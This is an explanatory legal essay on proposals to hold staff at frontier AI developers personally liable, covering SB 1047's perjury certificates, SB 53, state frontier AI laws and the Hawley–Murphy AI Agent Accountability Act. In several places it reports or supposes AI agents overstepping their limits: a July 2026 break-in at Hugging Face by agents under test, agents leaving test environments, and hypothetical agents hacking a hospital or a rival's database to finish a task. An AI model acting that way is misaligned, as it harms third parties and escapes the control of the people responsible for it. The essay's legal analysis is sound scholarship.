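# Proposals for individual legal liability of staff at frontier AI developers

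## How the law reaches a person inside a company

Individual liability means that a named person faces legal consequences, such as prison, a fine, an order to pay damages or the loss of a licence. Company liability falls on the company as a legal person, which can be fined but not imprisoned. Legislators and legal writers have proposed several ways to extend individual liability to people who work at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some proposals cover senior officers, the executives with authority over company-wide decisions, such as a chief executive or chief technology officer. Others are broad enough to cover junior engineers and researchers who have no say over releases or safety budgets.

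In October 2026 US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced a bill on hacking by AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Murphy said the bill would require heads of big AI companies to "develop responsibly or face prison time", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

### The employee and the employer

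An employee who commits a crime or a tort at work is personally liable for it, and a manager's order is generally no defence. Torts are civil wrongs, such as negligence and trespass, for which a court awards damages. An engineer who deliberately uses an AI agent to break into a rival's servers has broken computer-crime law whether or not anyone at the company approved, and the rival can sue the engineer personally. The proposals would extend this existing liability to people who took no direct part in the harm, or to conduct that no current offence covers.

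An employer can be liable in addition to the employee. In the United States, under the rule of respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), a company is responsible for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. The rule does not remove the employee's own liability. The Supreme Court applied it to crime in 1909, in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*. Prosecutors had charged both the railroad and its assistant traffic manager over illegal rebates to favoured shippers, and the railroad argued that a corporation could not be guilty of an individual employee's crime. The Court disagreed because a corporation acts only through its agents. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a practitioners' guide to criminal liability for generative AI, treats the case as the foundation of American company liability.

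England has a narrower rule for crime. For decades its courts looked for guilt in the company's "directing mind and will", which in a large company meant the board and hardly anyone below it. Parliament began to loosen this in 2023, starting with economic crimes. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) says that under the current test the company is guilty only if the offender was a senior manager using the authority of that post. If an ordinary engineer hacks a competitor to help the firm, the firm could therefore be guilty in America but not in England. The two countries mostly agree on torts, since English employers, like American ones, are liable for those of ordinary employees.

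Both countries' rules depend on a human with a guilty mind, which makes them hard to apply to an AI agent, since it is not an employee, much less a senior manager. Slabe argues that for this reason no criminal offence squarely fits the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing, although a person who did the same things would have committed several. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would close the gap by treating an AI system's conduct as that of the firm that controls it and benefits from it. Slabe prefers a failure-to-prevent offence, which makes a company guilty if it does not prevent a specified harm, unless it proves that it took reasonable precautions. Either change would leave the legal position of people inside the company about the same. Slabe expects a conviction to affect them indirectly, through shareholders' capital and officers' careers,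 and the case for individual liability begins with doubt about whether that is enough.

Even where an employee is plainly at fault, prosecutors and claimants usually pursue the company. The company has the money, and a claimant who sues it must show that somebody was careless on the job but can often do so without identifying who. Knowledge in a large firm is also scattered. One team runs a test, another writes the summary, and an executive reads two lines of it, so no single person knows everything that a prosecutor has to prove. Companies are more willing to settle than individuals facing prison, who have much more reason to fight. The courier UPS paid $40 million to end a federal case over shipments for online pharmacies, as Just Security recounts.

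### The ladder of mental elements

Most crimes have two parts: an act and a mental element, the state of mind a prosecutor must prove. Inside an AI company, the mental element will usually decide the case, because the act, such as approving a release, is ordinary work. American lawyers take most of their terms for mental states from the Model Penal Code, a model statute that the American Law Institute completed in 1962. The Code has four levels of fault: purpose (commonly called intent), knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability ranks below these because it requires no proof of fault.

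Suppose a frontier developer sells an AI agent that does office work on its customers' computers. While working for one customer, the agent breaks into a hospital's network and makes patient records unavailable for two days. The developer's chief technology officer had approved the agent's release. She approves it in all the versions of this case that follow, but what she knew, wanted or tried to find out varies.

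An employee acts with intent if she releases an AI agent so that it will attack hospitals, perhaps to sell them the repair. This is far-fetched for a frontier developer, though prosecutors sometimes prove intent against executives. Five officers of Backpage, a classified-advertising site, pleaded guilty or were convicted at trial after the government showed that the company had edited prostitution advertisements and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators. Intent also matters when a developer is accused of helping a customer commit a crime. According to Just Security's reading of the cases, knowing about the misuse is generally not enough, and the prosecutor needs evidence of purposeful assistance. Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, took the same position in an August 2025 speech on digital assets, saying that "merely writing code,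 without ill-intent, is not a crime."

She acts with knowledge if she does not want the attack but is practically certain that it will happen, because in every test the agent broke into any network that blocked it from finishing its task. If she tells the testers to stop sending results, American courts call that wilful blindness and can treat it as knowledge. If a statute requires a "wilful" violation, the prosecutor must usually also prove that she knew her conduct was unlawful.

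Recklessness is consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Suppose a memo reports that an AI agent attacked outside systems in three of two hundred trial runs, and the person in charge of the release reads and understands it but releases the agent on schedule because a competitor is launching that week. Indiana prosecutors argued similarly against Ford after a fire in a Pinto's fuel tank killed three people. They said the company's executives knew of the defect and put savings first. The defendant was Ford, not its executives, and the jury acquitted. A California jury did convict Marjorie Knoller, whose two dogs killed a neighbour after about thirty earlier incidents and repeated warnings to muzzle and train them. Just Security infers that an AI developer would probably have to ignore warnings about as specific as Knoller's before a prosecution could succeed, and rates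 the present risk as low. That seems right as a description of past practice, but it is a weaker guide to the future because each published case of an agent leaving its test environment makes it harder to call the next one unforeseeable.

Criminal negligence is a gross failure to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. In this version there is no memo. The chief technology officer never asked what the agent does when something blocks it, though anyone competent in her job would have. An ordinary lapse, such as running the right test a little carelessly, can be enough for a civil negligence claim but normally not for a crime.

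Under strict liability, she is liable because the attack happened, even though she ordered the tests, read the results, delayed the launch twice and fixed what the testers found. Slabe notes that the US Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to public welfare offences and regulatory crimes with modest penalties. Tort law allows it more broadly. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued that frontier development should be treated like keeping wild animals, where the owner pays for the damage however careful he was. His proposal concerns developers' liability and does not single out their staff.

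For AI, lowering the standard from recklessness to negligence is probably the step that matters most. To prove recklessness, a prosecutor needs evidence such as a memo warning of the danger, and proof that the officer understood it. Negligence requires neither, so an officer gains nothing by staying ignorant. However, the law can then punish someone who honestly never saw the danger.

Under existing criminal law, prosecutors can also charge the person closest to the harm rather than the decision-makers. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and later charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device.

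### Criminal, regulatory and civil consequences

The same release can lead to criminal, regulatory and civil cases. In a criminal case, the state prosecutes, must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and can seek a prison sentence. In a regulatory case, a public authority seeks a penalty, the suspension of a licence or an order barring someone from a job. The standard of proof is usually lower, and the authority often does not have to prove any state of mind. In a civil suit, the injured party, here the hospital, seeks money and has to show only that its claim is more likely true than not.

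The American term "civil penalty" blurs the categories, because it means a sum that the state recovers, often through the civil courts, for breach of a regulatory duty. The penalty does not compensate the hospital, which has to bring its own claim.

Slabe wants a criminal offence because damages "only move money between two parties". A conviction publicly condemns the conduct. It can also support an order to withdraw a model, or put a company on probation while it builds a compliance programme under supervision. The difference is greater for an individual, because an employer can often reimburse an employee's damages and legal fees but cannot serve the employee's sentence.

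Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) describes a recent California statute, AB 316, that gives civil claimants some help. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. On that wording, neither the employer nor an engineer whom the hospital sued personally could use that defence.

### Whom the enacted frontier AI laws penalise

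Enacted frontier AI laws place their penalties almost entirely on companies. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies to a "large frontier developer", one with annual revenue above $500 million, and only the state's Attorney General can sue for it. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in force from January 1, 2027, also penalizes large frontier developers, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one under the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. Under the New York Legislature's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement falls on "the entity". Illinois' SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, has the same ceilings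 and starting date as New York's law, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the version Pritzker signed, applies the $1,000-a-day penalty to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model without a current disclosure. Because "person" includes an individual, the penalty could literally apply to an employee, but that reading seems unlikely because only the large frontier developer has a duty to file. In the European Union, Article 101 of the AI Act allows the European Commission to fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider can be a natural person, but that person would be fined for putting a model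 on the market, not for working at a company that did. None of these penalty provisions carries a prison term.

Congress has not overridden the state laws. Its leading frontier bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still under revision at the end of November 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, the sponsor of the rewrite, wants to preserve state rules that are stricter than the federal ones.

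### Ways to attach liability to a person

A proposal that goes beyond these laws needs a fact that ties liability to a particular individual. There are five main candidates.

- By signature: an officer signs a safety certificate, a statement to a public authority that the company has met its safety duties, and commits perjury if she knows that it is materially false and the law treats the certificate as an oath. Early drafts of California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, took this route.
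- By reckless act: a person commits a crime by running or releasing a system in conscious disregard of the danger. The Hawley–Murphy bill is close to this type. As MeriTalk describes its provisions, they cover "operators" and "developers" of AI agents, and either word can mean a company, so Murphy's remark about prison for company heads needs checking against the bill's text.
- By forbidden act: the legislature bans a kind of system, or bans building it without a licence, and a person who knowingly builds one is guilty even if nothing goes wrong.
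- By office held: a senior officer answers for failures in the part of the company that she runs, whether or not she took part in them.
- By civil suit: the people whom the system harmed sue an officer or employee by name and ask for damages.

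## Safety certificates signed under penalty of perjury

An officer who knowingly signs a false safety certificate can be guilty of perjury even if nobody is hurt and she approved nothing dangerous.

California's SB 1047 would have required such certificates from frontier developers. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, and the legislature had amended it six times by early June, so early descriptions of the certificate may be out of date. The bill covered AI models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. Only a handful of companies could train at that scale in April 2024, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024).

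### What developers had to certify

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), provided for three certificates, all to be submitted to a planned Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology. The Division would have reviewed the yearly certificates, published summaries of its findings and advised the Attorney General on possible violations, but it would have had no power to prosecute.

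A developer could file the pre-training certificate if it made a "positive safety determination", meaning that it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to having one. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and causing at least $500 million of damage, either through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or by acting autonomously in ways that would be criminal for a human. Other threats of similar gravity also counted. Because the model did not exist yet, the developer had to argue by comparison. It could make the determination if the new model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that plainly lacked such capabilities, or than one that already had a determination. Once the developer certified the basis for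 its conclusion, it was exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

A developer that could not make the determination in advance had to test the finished model and try again. If it could then make the determination, it had to file a post-training certificate with its reasons, test methods and results within 90 days, and no later than 30 days after putting the model into commercial, public or widespread use.

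For models that never qualified, the chief technology officer "or a more senior corporate officer" had to certify each year that the company had complied with its safety duties. The certificate also had to describe the model's hazardous capabilities, give the test results, and assess the risk that the company's safety protocol would not be enough to prevent harm. A developer could therefore report a bad test result without making the certificate false.

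The bill specified a signer only for the yearly certificate. A person would also have had to sign the other two on the company's behalf, but the bill let the company choose who. The company could have chosen an engineer with no authority over the release.

The table shows which certificates carried the words "under penalty of perjury" in each version.

| Version in 2024 | Before training | After training | Every year |
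|---|---|---|---|
| February 7 | Perjury | No perjury | No perjury |
| April 8 | Perjury | No perjury | No perjury |
| April 16 | Perjury | Perjury | Perjury |
| June 5 | Perjury | Perjury | Perjury |
| After the Assembly committee's June amendments | Abolished | Abolished | Perjury |
| After the August 15 amendments | Abolished | Abolished | No perjury |

In February the perjury wording applied only to the pre-training certificate, probably because a developer that filed it was exempting itself from regulation on its own word, before anyone could test the model. But a developer that made the same determination after training got similar relief without the threat of prosecution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee suggested in its analysis that Wiener "harmonize the certification process at all points in the development process".

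The California Legislature's April 8 text still left the perjury wording out of the post-training and yearly certificates. Its April 16 text, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), added it to both. This exposed senior officers, specified by title, to perjury liability, because they had to sign the yearly certificate. The April 16 text also made the pre-training determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption".

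On June 5 the California Legislature relaxed the exemption's requirements so that a developer had to show only "reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability. The new text defined this as less than "full certainty or practical certainty".

Later that month the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed the exemption, and with it the certificates before and after training. Its analysis for the June 18 hearing, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), criticised the bill for asking developers to assess a model "before it exists". It also argued that if very large models are inherently risky, it makes little sense to exempt some of them. The committee kept the yearly certificate and extended it to every covered model, for as long as the developer used the model commercially or offered it to the public.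 A later summary of the bill, on Plural Policy's *Scott Wiener* page, still attaches the perjury wording to the certificate.

### Perjury in California

SB 1047 did not define perjury. It relied on section 118 of the state's Penal Code, under which a prosecutor has to prove five things:

- the defendant made a statement under oath, or certified it under penalty of perjury where state law provides for that;
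- the statement was false;
- it was material;
- she knew that it was false;
- she made it wilfully, meaning that she intended to state a falsehood under penalty of perjury.

A statement is material if it could have influenced the decision for which it was made. Under section 123, a defendant can be convicted without having known that the statement was material, and even if it changed nothing. A false result for a hazardous capability test would easily be material, because the Division and the Attorney General would have relied on it, but a wrong start date for a training run probably would not. Section 118 also bars a conviction when the only proof of falsity is the contradicting testimony of one person other than the defendant, so one former employee's word would not have been enough without test logs, messages or a second witness.

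The sentence, under section 126, is two, three or four years. Offenders normally serve it in county jail, not state prison.

Section 125 treats an unqualified statement of something a person does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement of something she knows to be false. Someone who vouches for a fact in a safety certificate without knowing whether it is true can therefore be in the same position as a liar.

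### One false certificate and three signers

Suppose a developer's safety protocol includes a test in which outside experts adapt the model and then see whether it can disable the control software of a simulated power grid. The model disables it and so fails the test, but the yearly certificate states that it passed, and the chief technology officer signs the certificate. The certificate is false and material in each of the following cases, so her liability for perjury depends on her state of mind.

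In one case she has read the test report and knows the model failed, but she signs anyway because the company has promised the model to customers by the end of the month. This is perjury even if the engineers fix the model a week later and no real grid ever fails. Her belief that the test was badly designed does not help her, because she could have reported the failure and added her criticism.

In another case, she signs without opening the report. She does not know that the model failed, so it seems a prosecutor cannot prove knowledge. However, she has stated without qualification that it passed when she does not know whether it did, which may be enough under section 125. The outcome would probably depend on why she thought the statement was true. California's standard jury instructions tell jurors to acquit a defendant who actually believed her statement, even if she was mistaken. She therefore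 has a good defence if the head of testing had told her that morning that the model had passed, however lazy she was about the report, but a poor one if nobody had told her anything and she signed just to get the paperwork done.

In the last case, the officer reads the report and questions the team before signing, but the testing software has recorded the failure as a pass. She has not committed perjury, because she believed what she certified and had grounds for believing it. Perhaps a more careful officer would have asked for the raw logs. That would matter in a negligence case, but carelessness about an honestly held belief is not perjury in any form.

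The legislature added a good-faith clause to SB 1047 in March 2024, but it concerned only the company's compliance and applied only to the determination before training. A developer that made a good-faith error in that determination counted as compliant if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing the training and stopped operating the model until it met the bill's other requirements. An officer who signed a mistaken yearly certificate would have had to rely on the Penal Code for a defense.

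### The dispute over jail

Opponents attacked the certificates early. In April, CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, complained of "excessively harsh penalties, including potentially criminal liability", and gave the perjury wording as its example. It objected partly to the degree of certainty that the determination required. The Senate committee's analysis quotes opponents who called the certification requirements "unaccountably broad and hopelessly unworkable". Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, wrote that developers would have to guard against "every conceivable harm - and many inconceivable ones". The most alarming claim came in the summer of 2024 from Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups. It said developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how others would misuse their software.

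Wiener replied that perjury requires a knowing lie and that nobody would go to prison for an honest mistake. *Misrepresentations of California's AI Safety Bill*, a Brookings Institution article from that September, supported his position.

The text of SB 1047 contradicts Y Combinator's claim. An officer who honestly certified a developer's determination would not have committed perjury, even if a rival knew of risks the developer had missed. The determination was "unreasonable" if it ignored reasonably foreseeable risks, which included any risk already identified by another developer of a comparable model, by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or by certain other bodies. Read literally, this covered risks that a rival had found in its own tests and never published, which seems hard on the developer. A developer that made an unreasonable determination still owed all the duties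 it had hoped to avoid, and the Attorney General could then seek a civil penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

Founders of young start-ups were also unlikely to have to sign a certificate, because from June 5 the bill covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing power for it cost more than $100 million.

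Wiener's reply was right on the main point, but "only knowing lies" slightly understates the bill's reach, because section 125 can also treat an officer as lying if she certifies something without knowing whether it is true. This could realistically happen in a large company, where a chief technology officer signs many documents and other people run the tests. Still, it is not obviously unfair to expect an officer to read the results before she certifies them to the state.

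CalChamber also argued that the bill created a "perpetual catch-22", because a developer had to make its safety determination before training a model but could not test the model until it was trained. The Senate committee's staff answered that the developer only had to "determine whether it can make" the determination. If it could not, it could still train the model with safeguards in place, and the staff expected most developers to do this. The staff read the text correctly, but their reading also means that few officers would have signed the pre-training certificate, and that those who did would have been making a prediction. It is hard to prove that someone knew a prediction was false unless their own emails contradict it. The Assembly committee nevertheless agreed with CalChamber that the arrangement put developers in an impossible position, and this was one of its reasons for abolishing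 the exemption.

The yearly certificate had a more serious problem with vagueness. Its signer had to certify compliance with the whole list of safety duties, many of which called for judgment. Under the April 16 text, cybersecurity protections had to be "appropriate in light of the risks", including the risk from highly skilled and well-funded attackers. The company could not train a model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, and it had to take other measures that were "reasonably necessary". The Senate committee's staff conceded that the language was "arguably overly vague" and noted how often the bill used "reasonable" and related words. The June definition of reasonable assurance helped a little, but only with one of these standards.

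Vague duties make a perjury conviction harder. If an officer certifies that the company's protections are appropriate, a prosecutor has to show that she did not believe it, perhaps with a message in which she called the protections hopeless. An expert's disagreement with her would not be enough. Courts are also reluctant to convict people over statements that are literally true but misleading, a position that the US Supreme Court took on federal perjury in *Bronston v. United States* (1973).

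The same vagueness makes an honest signer uncomfortable. She cannot know that the protections are appropriate as she can know a test result. At best she believes they are, and sometimes she thinks only that they are probably good enough. If the certificate requires her to state compliance without qualification, she may worry about section 125 even though prosecution is unlikely. She may also prefer that nobody put doubts about the protections in writing.

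The drafters could have dealt with most of this by letting the officer certify to the best of her knowledge after reasonable inquiry. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 includes a similar qualification in one of its certificates for company accounts. SB 1047 left the format of the yearly certificate to the Frontier Model Division, which might have allowed or refused such wording. The signer could at least have stated her doubts in the bill's required assessment of the risk that the safety protocol was insufficient.

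The bill's critics were right that it contained a criminal penalty. The legislature's lawyers stated in every summary from February to June that it expanded the crime of perjury. But the critics were wrong about what would trigger the penalty. An officer who read the evidence, reported it accurately and believed the rest of her certificate would have faced little risk of conviction, though she might still have wanted legal advice when she signed.

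### The August amendments and the veto

Wiener dropped the perjury penalty on August 15, 2024, along with the Frontier Model Division. He made both changes on industry advice, according to the history of the bill on Kris Yotam's wiki, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. His office maintained that opponents had misrepresented the provision, but also said civil penalties would be enough to deter lying to the government.

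The amended bill still required the chief technology officer or a more senior officer to sign a yearly statement of compliance, which now went to the Attorney General. The company also had to describe how the signer had verified compliance and which materials she had reviewed. This was a sensible way to deal with officers who sign without reading the test report, since they would have had to admit it or invent a review. But the bill no longer made a false statement punishable by prison, and the company would pay any civil penalties.

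The Assembly passed this version on August 28 and the Senate on August 29, according to the California Legislature's enrolled copy. Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. In his veto message, he criticised the bill for focusing on the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and warned that it could give the public a false sense of security. The perjury penalty had been removed six weeks before the veto, so the veto is no evidence that he would have rejected that penalty.

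### SB 53's rule on false statements

Wiener's 2025 bill, SB 53, left out both the certificate and the signer. The Act instead prohibits companies that are frontier developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about their compliance with the safety framework that the Act requires them to publish.

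Before passing the rule, the legislature exempted statements that were "made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances" and cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a list of amendments by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

The exception protects a company only if its statement was both made in good faith and reasonable, so SB 53 requires a less culpable state of mind than perjury does. Suppose the developer in the power-grid example publishes the same false test result. If its chief technology officer knew of the failure, she did not act in good faith and the company is liable. If she approved the statement without reading the report, she may have acted in good faith, but the statement would be hard to call reasonable. The company is probably still liable, though a prosecutor would struggle to prove perjury.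 If she read everything and the testing software was at fault, the exception should protect the company. SB 53 also covers misleading statements, so a developer cannot escape liability just because its words are literally true.

California's final rule is easier to break than the law against perjury, but the penalties are much lighter and fall only on the company, even if the chief technology officer wrote the lie herself. For a company just above the Act's revenue threshold of $500 million, the maximum penalty is about 0.2% of one year's revenue. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 would have set the maximum for a first violation at 10% of a computing cost that had to exceed $100 million, so at least $10 million.

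### Senator Wyden's privacy bill

US Senator Ron Wyden's Mind Your Own Business Act, a federal data privacy bill introduced in 2019 that Congress did not pass, would have required large companies that hold personal data to report yearly to the Federal Trade Commission on how they protect it. The chief executive and the senior officers for privacy and information security would have had to certify that the report met the Act's requirements. An officer who certified a report knowing that it did not could have received up to 10 years in prison, and one who did so intentionally up to 20. Officers could also have been fined, with larger fines for those with higher pay.

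These maximums are far above California's four years for perjury and follow the pattern of Sarbanes-Oxley. Wyden's bill also created its own offence with its own mental element, whereas SB 1047 relied on the general crime of perjury and its existing rules. Wyden's bill explicitly required that the officer know the report was deficient, and it contained nothing like section 125. A federal court might still find a chief executive wilfully blind, but it would not convict her merely for signing a report she had not read.

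## Crimes of reckless or careless development

A crime of reckless or careless development punishes a person for how they built or ran an AI system, regardless of what they told the state about it. Drafters have to decide how careless the person must have been, and whether the system must have caused harm or whether endangering people is enough.

### The AI Agent Accountability Act

The AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that Senators Hawley and Murphy announced on October 1, 2026, would create two such offences in US federal law. It addresses a gap in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking statute, which according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) punishes intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's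 computer-crime section, who would not use the current statute to bring a charge when an agent hacks someone unprompted. Bailey also doubted that amending the statute would help, because he thought hacking law should be "technology neutral". But a neutral rule would have to cover every program that strays into someone else's computer, including a badly written web crawler, which is one reason to name AI agents in the law.

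On September 30, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee chaired by Hawley that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, can limit hacking law. He encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The bill seems to stop short of strict liability, though how far short depends on details that its sponsors have described differently.

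One offence concerns operators, the people or businesses that run an agent. As MeriTalk describes it, the bill would apply provisions of the hacking statute to operators that knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. It is unclear whether the operator or the agent must be reckless. Suppose a shop manager asks an agent to collect competitors' prices, and it breaks into a competitor's database to get them. If "recklessly" describes the agent, the manager is guilty if she knew she was running it, even if she had no idea it could hack, which is close to strict liability. A court would also have to decide whether a piece of software consciously disregarded a risk.

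If "recklessly" describes the operator, the prosecutor must show that the manager knew the agent was dangerous, for example because it had broken into another shop's database the week before, and ran it anyway. Hawley's account supports this reading. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he wrote in a *Washington Post* op-ed on September 29 that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". American courts would probably prefer this reading too, because they usually presume that Congress wants a guilty mind for each fact that makes conduct criminal. The phrase may come from existing law, under which someone who intentionally breaks into a computer and recklessly damages it can get up to five years in prison. If so, the bill would replace the requirement of an intentional break-in with one of knowingly running an agent.

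Under the other offence, a developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to implement reasonable safeguards against hacking when it knew, or had reason to know, of its agent's hacking capabilities. As MeriTalk words it, the developer would be liable even if the agent never hacked anyone. However, the senators present the bill as a response to hacking incidents, and its text may well require an incident for liability.

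Hawley had described a narrower crime in an op-ed two days earlier. It would let prosecutors charge companies that know their agents are capable of criminal conduct and fail to create reasonable safeguards. He used a different standard, reckless design, for making corporations liable for what their agents do. Either the sponsors lowered the mental element of the crime from knowing to having reason to know, or the later summary conflates a criminal standard with a civil one.

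The bill would also let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence. Such a suit could stop a dangerous product without anyone going to prison.

The bill is not law, and it has little time left in the present Congress. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported that the senators had "introduced" it, but Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that they "announced" it. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) treated its passage as hypothetical on November 9. Nine days later, Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) discussed it among proposals for the Congress that convenes in January 2027. Unpassed bills lapse before the new Congress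 convenes, so the sponsors would have to start again.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will then hold the Senate by 56 seats to 44, which helps Murphy. Hawley has won less support from his own party, and most of the other Republicans at his hearing were more worried about falling behind China. President Trump, who has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation, could veto the bill.

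### Whether company heads could go to prison

Other descriptions of the bill only partly support Murphy's claim that it threatens company heads with prison. Hawley wrote of "corporations" in his op-ed, and Dickinson Wright says the bill aims to hold companies criminally liable. Crowell & Moring say it creates "causes of action", a term lawyers normally use for civil claims. Hawley did say the proposal would increase criminal penalties, but MeriTalk's account of the announced bill gives no maximum sentence.

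This does not rule prison out. Federal criminal statutes commonly apply to a "person" or to "whoever" does something, and both words cover humans as well as companies. Senator Hawley's office (2026) has also described another of his bills, the GUARD Act on chatbots and children, as penalising "companies", in *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*. But the text he introduced in October 2025 made it a crime for anyone to design, develop or offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it risked drawing minors into sexually explicit conduct. That could include an engineer, although the maximum penalty was a fine of $100,000 per offence. The US Senate's *S. 3062* (2025), the version that the Judiciary Committee sent to the full Senate, names Murphy as a co-sponsor.

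If the AI Agent Accountability Act defines "developer" to include individuals, a chief executive might count as one. If it does not, prosecutors could still try to charge her as an accomplice, because federal law punishes anyone who aids a crime as though she had committed it. An accomplice must intend to help the crime happen and must know the facts that make it a crime. A chief executive who told her staff to remove the safeguards, knowing what the agent could do, would risk conviction, but one who only had reason to know would probably not be convicted, even if the company were. Prosecutors might turn to the responsible officer doctrine, under which a manager can be guilty of certain violations that she had the power to prevent, but courts have developed it mainly for food, drugs and similar public welfare regulation.

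The operator's offence may fit junior staff better than executives. When a frontier developer tests an agent, an engineer usually starts the run, and the chief executive may not know about it. If "operator" means whoever starts the agent, the bill would apply first to the engineer, although Murphy advertises it as a threat to company heads. The drafters could avoid this by limiting "operator" to the business that controls the agent, but they would then need another provision to hold the chief executive liable.

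### What "reason to know" does to the crime

The term "reason to know" comes from civil law. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, someone has reason to know a fact if she has information from which a reasonable person would infer it. Even without such information, she "should know" the fact if she would have discovered it by taking reasonable care.

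Take the chief technology officer whose office agent breaks into a hospital's network. She has read that an earlier version attacked outside systems during tests and that the new version is better at finding security holes, but she has never connected the two reports. She does not know that the new agent can hack, but she has reason to know. If instead nobody ran any tests and she has seen no reports, she should have known, because a competent officer would have ordered the tests, but it is harder to say that she had reason to know.

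The phrase therefore prevents an officer from escaping liability by refusing to draw an obvious conclusion, but she may be safer if the reports never reach her. A "should have known" standard would remove that advantage, as a negligence standard does.

In practice the phrase may make little difference to a frontier developer, because the bill concerns knowledge of what an agent *can* do. These companies test their models for hacking ability, and their senior officers will usually know the results. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that after several incidents a company can no longer say it did not know that its agents could behave this way. This does not establish that the company now hacks "knowingly" under existing law, because repeated incidents show only that another might happen, not that it is practically certain. But knowledge of the capability is enough for the proposed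 developer's offence, so Kajunju's point would be hard to answer there.

"Reason to know" would matter more for a small company that builds a product on someone else's model. Its founders may have read the model's published safety report without thinking about what it implied for their own software.

Once the prosecutor has shown that a frontier developer knew of the capability, the case depends on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable. Car makers know that their cars can kill pedestrians, but that knowledge does not make every defective brake a crime. If "reasonable" means what it means in a civil suit, the bill would criminalize ordinary carelessness, such as one badly configured firewall.

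Vague standards would have helped an officer accused of perjury under SB 1047, but here they would hurt her. A jury would already know that the hospital's network had been wrecked when it decided whether the safeguards were reasonable, and her honest belief that they were reasonable would be no defence.

American law sometimes imprisons people for ordinary carelessness. The Clean Water Act allows up to a year in prison for negligently discharging a pollutant, and in *United States v. Hanousek* (1999) a federal appeals court held that prosecutors did not have to prove gross negligence. Edward Hanousek, who supervised a railway project in Alaska, was at home when a worker's digger broke an unprotected oil pipeline. He was sentenced to six months in prison. An officer who approved a weak test environment for an AI agent would be in a similar position. But Hanousek knew there was a pipeline to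 cover, and covering pipelines was a long-established practice, while developers have had little time to learn how to contain AI agents.

Courts may also require more proof than the words suggest. A federal drug law allows up to 20 years in prison for distributing certain chemicals "knowing, or having reasonable cause to believe" that someone will make illegal drugs from them. In *United States v. Saffo* (2000), one federal appeals court interpreted "reasonable cause to believe" as requiring something close to actual knowledge, judged from the defendant's own point of view. Another accepted a reasonable-person test in *United States v. Kaur* (2004). If courts followed *Saffo*, prosecutors would have to prove roughly what Hawley described in his op-ed.

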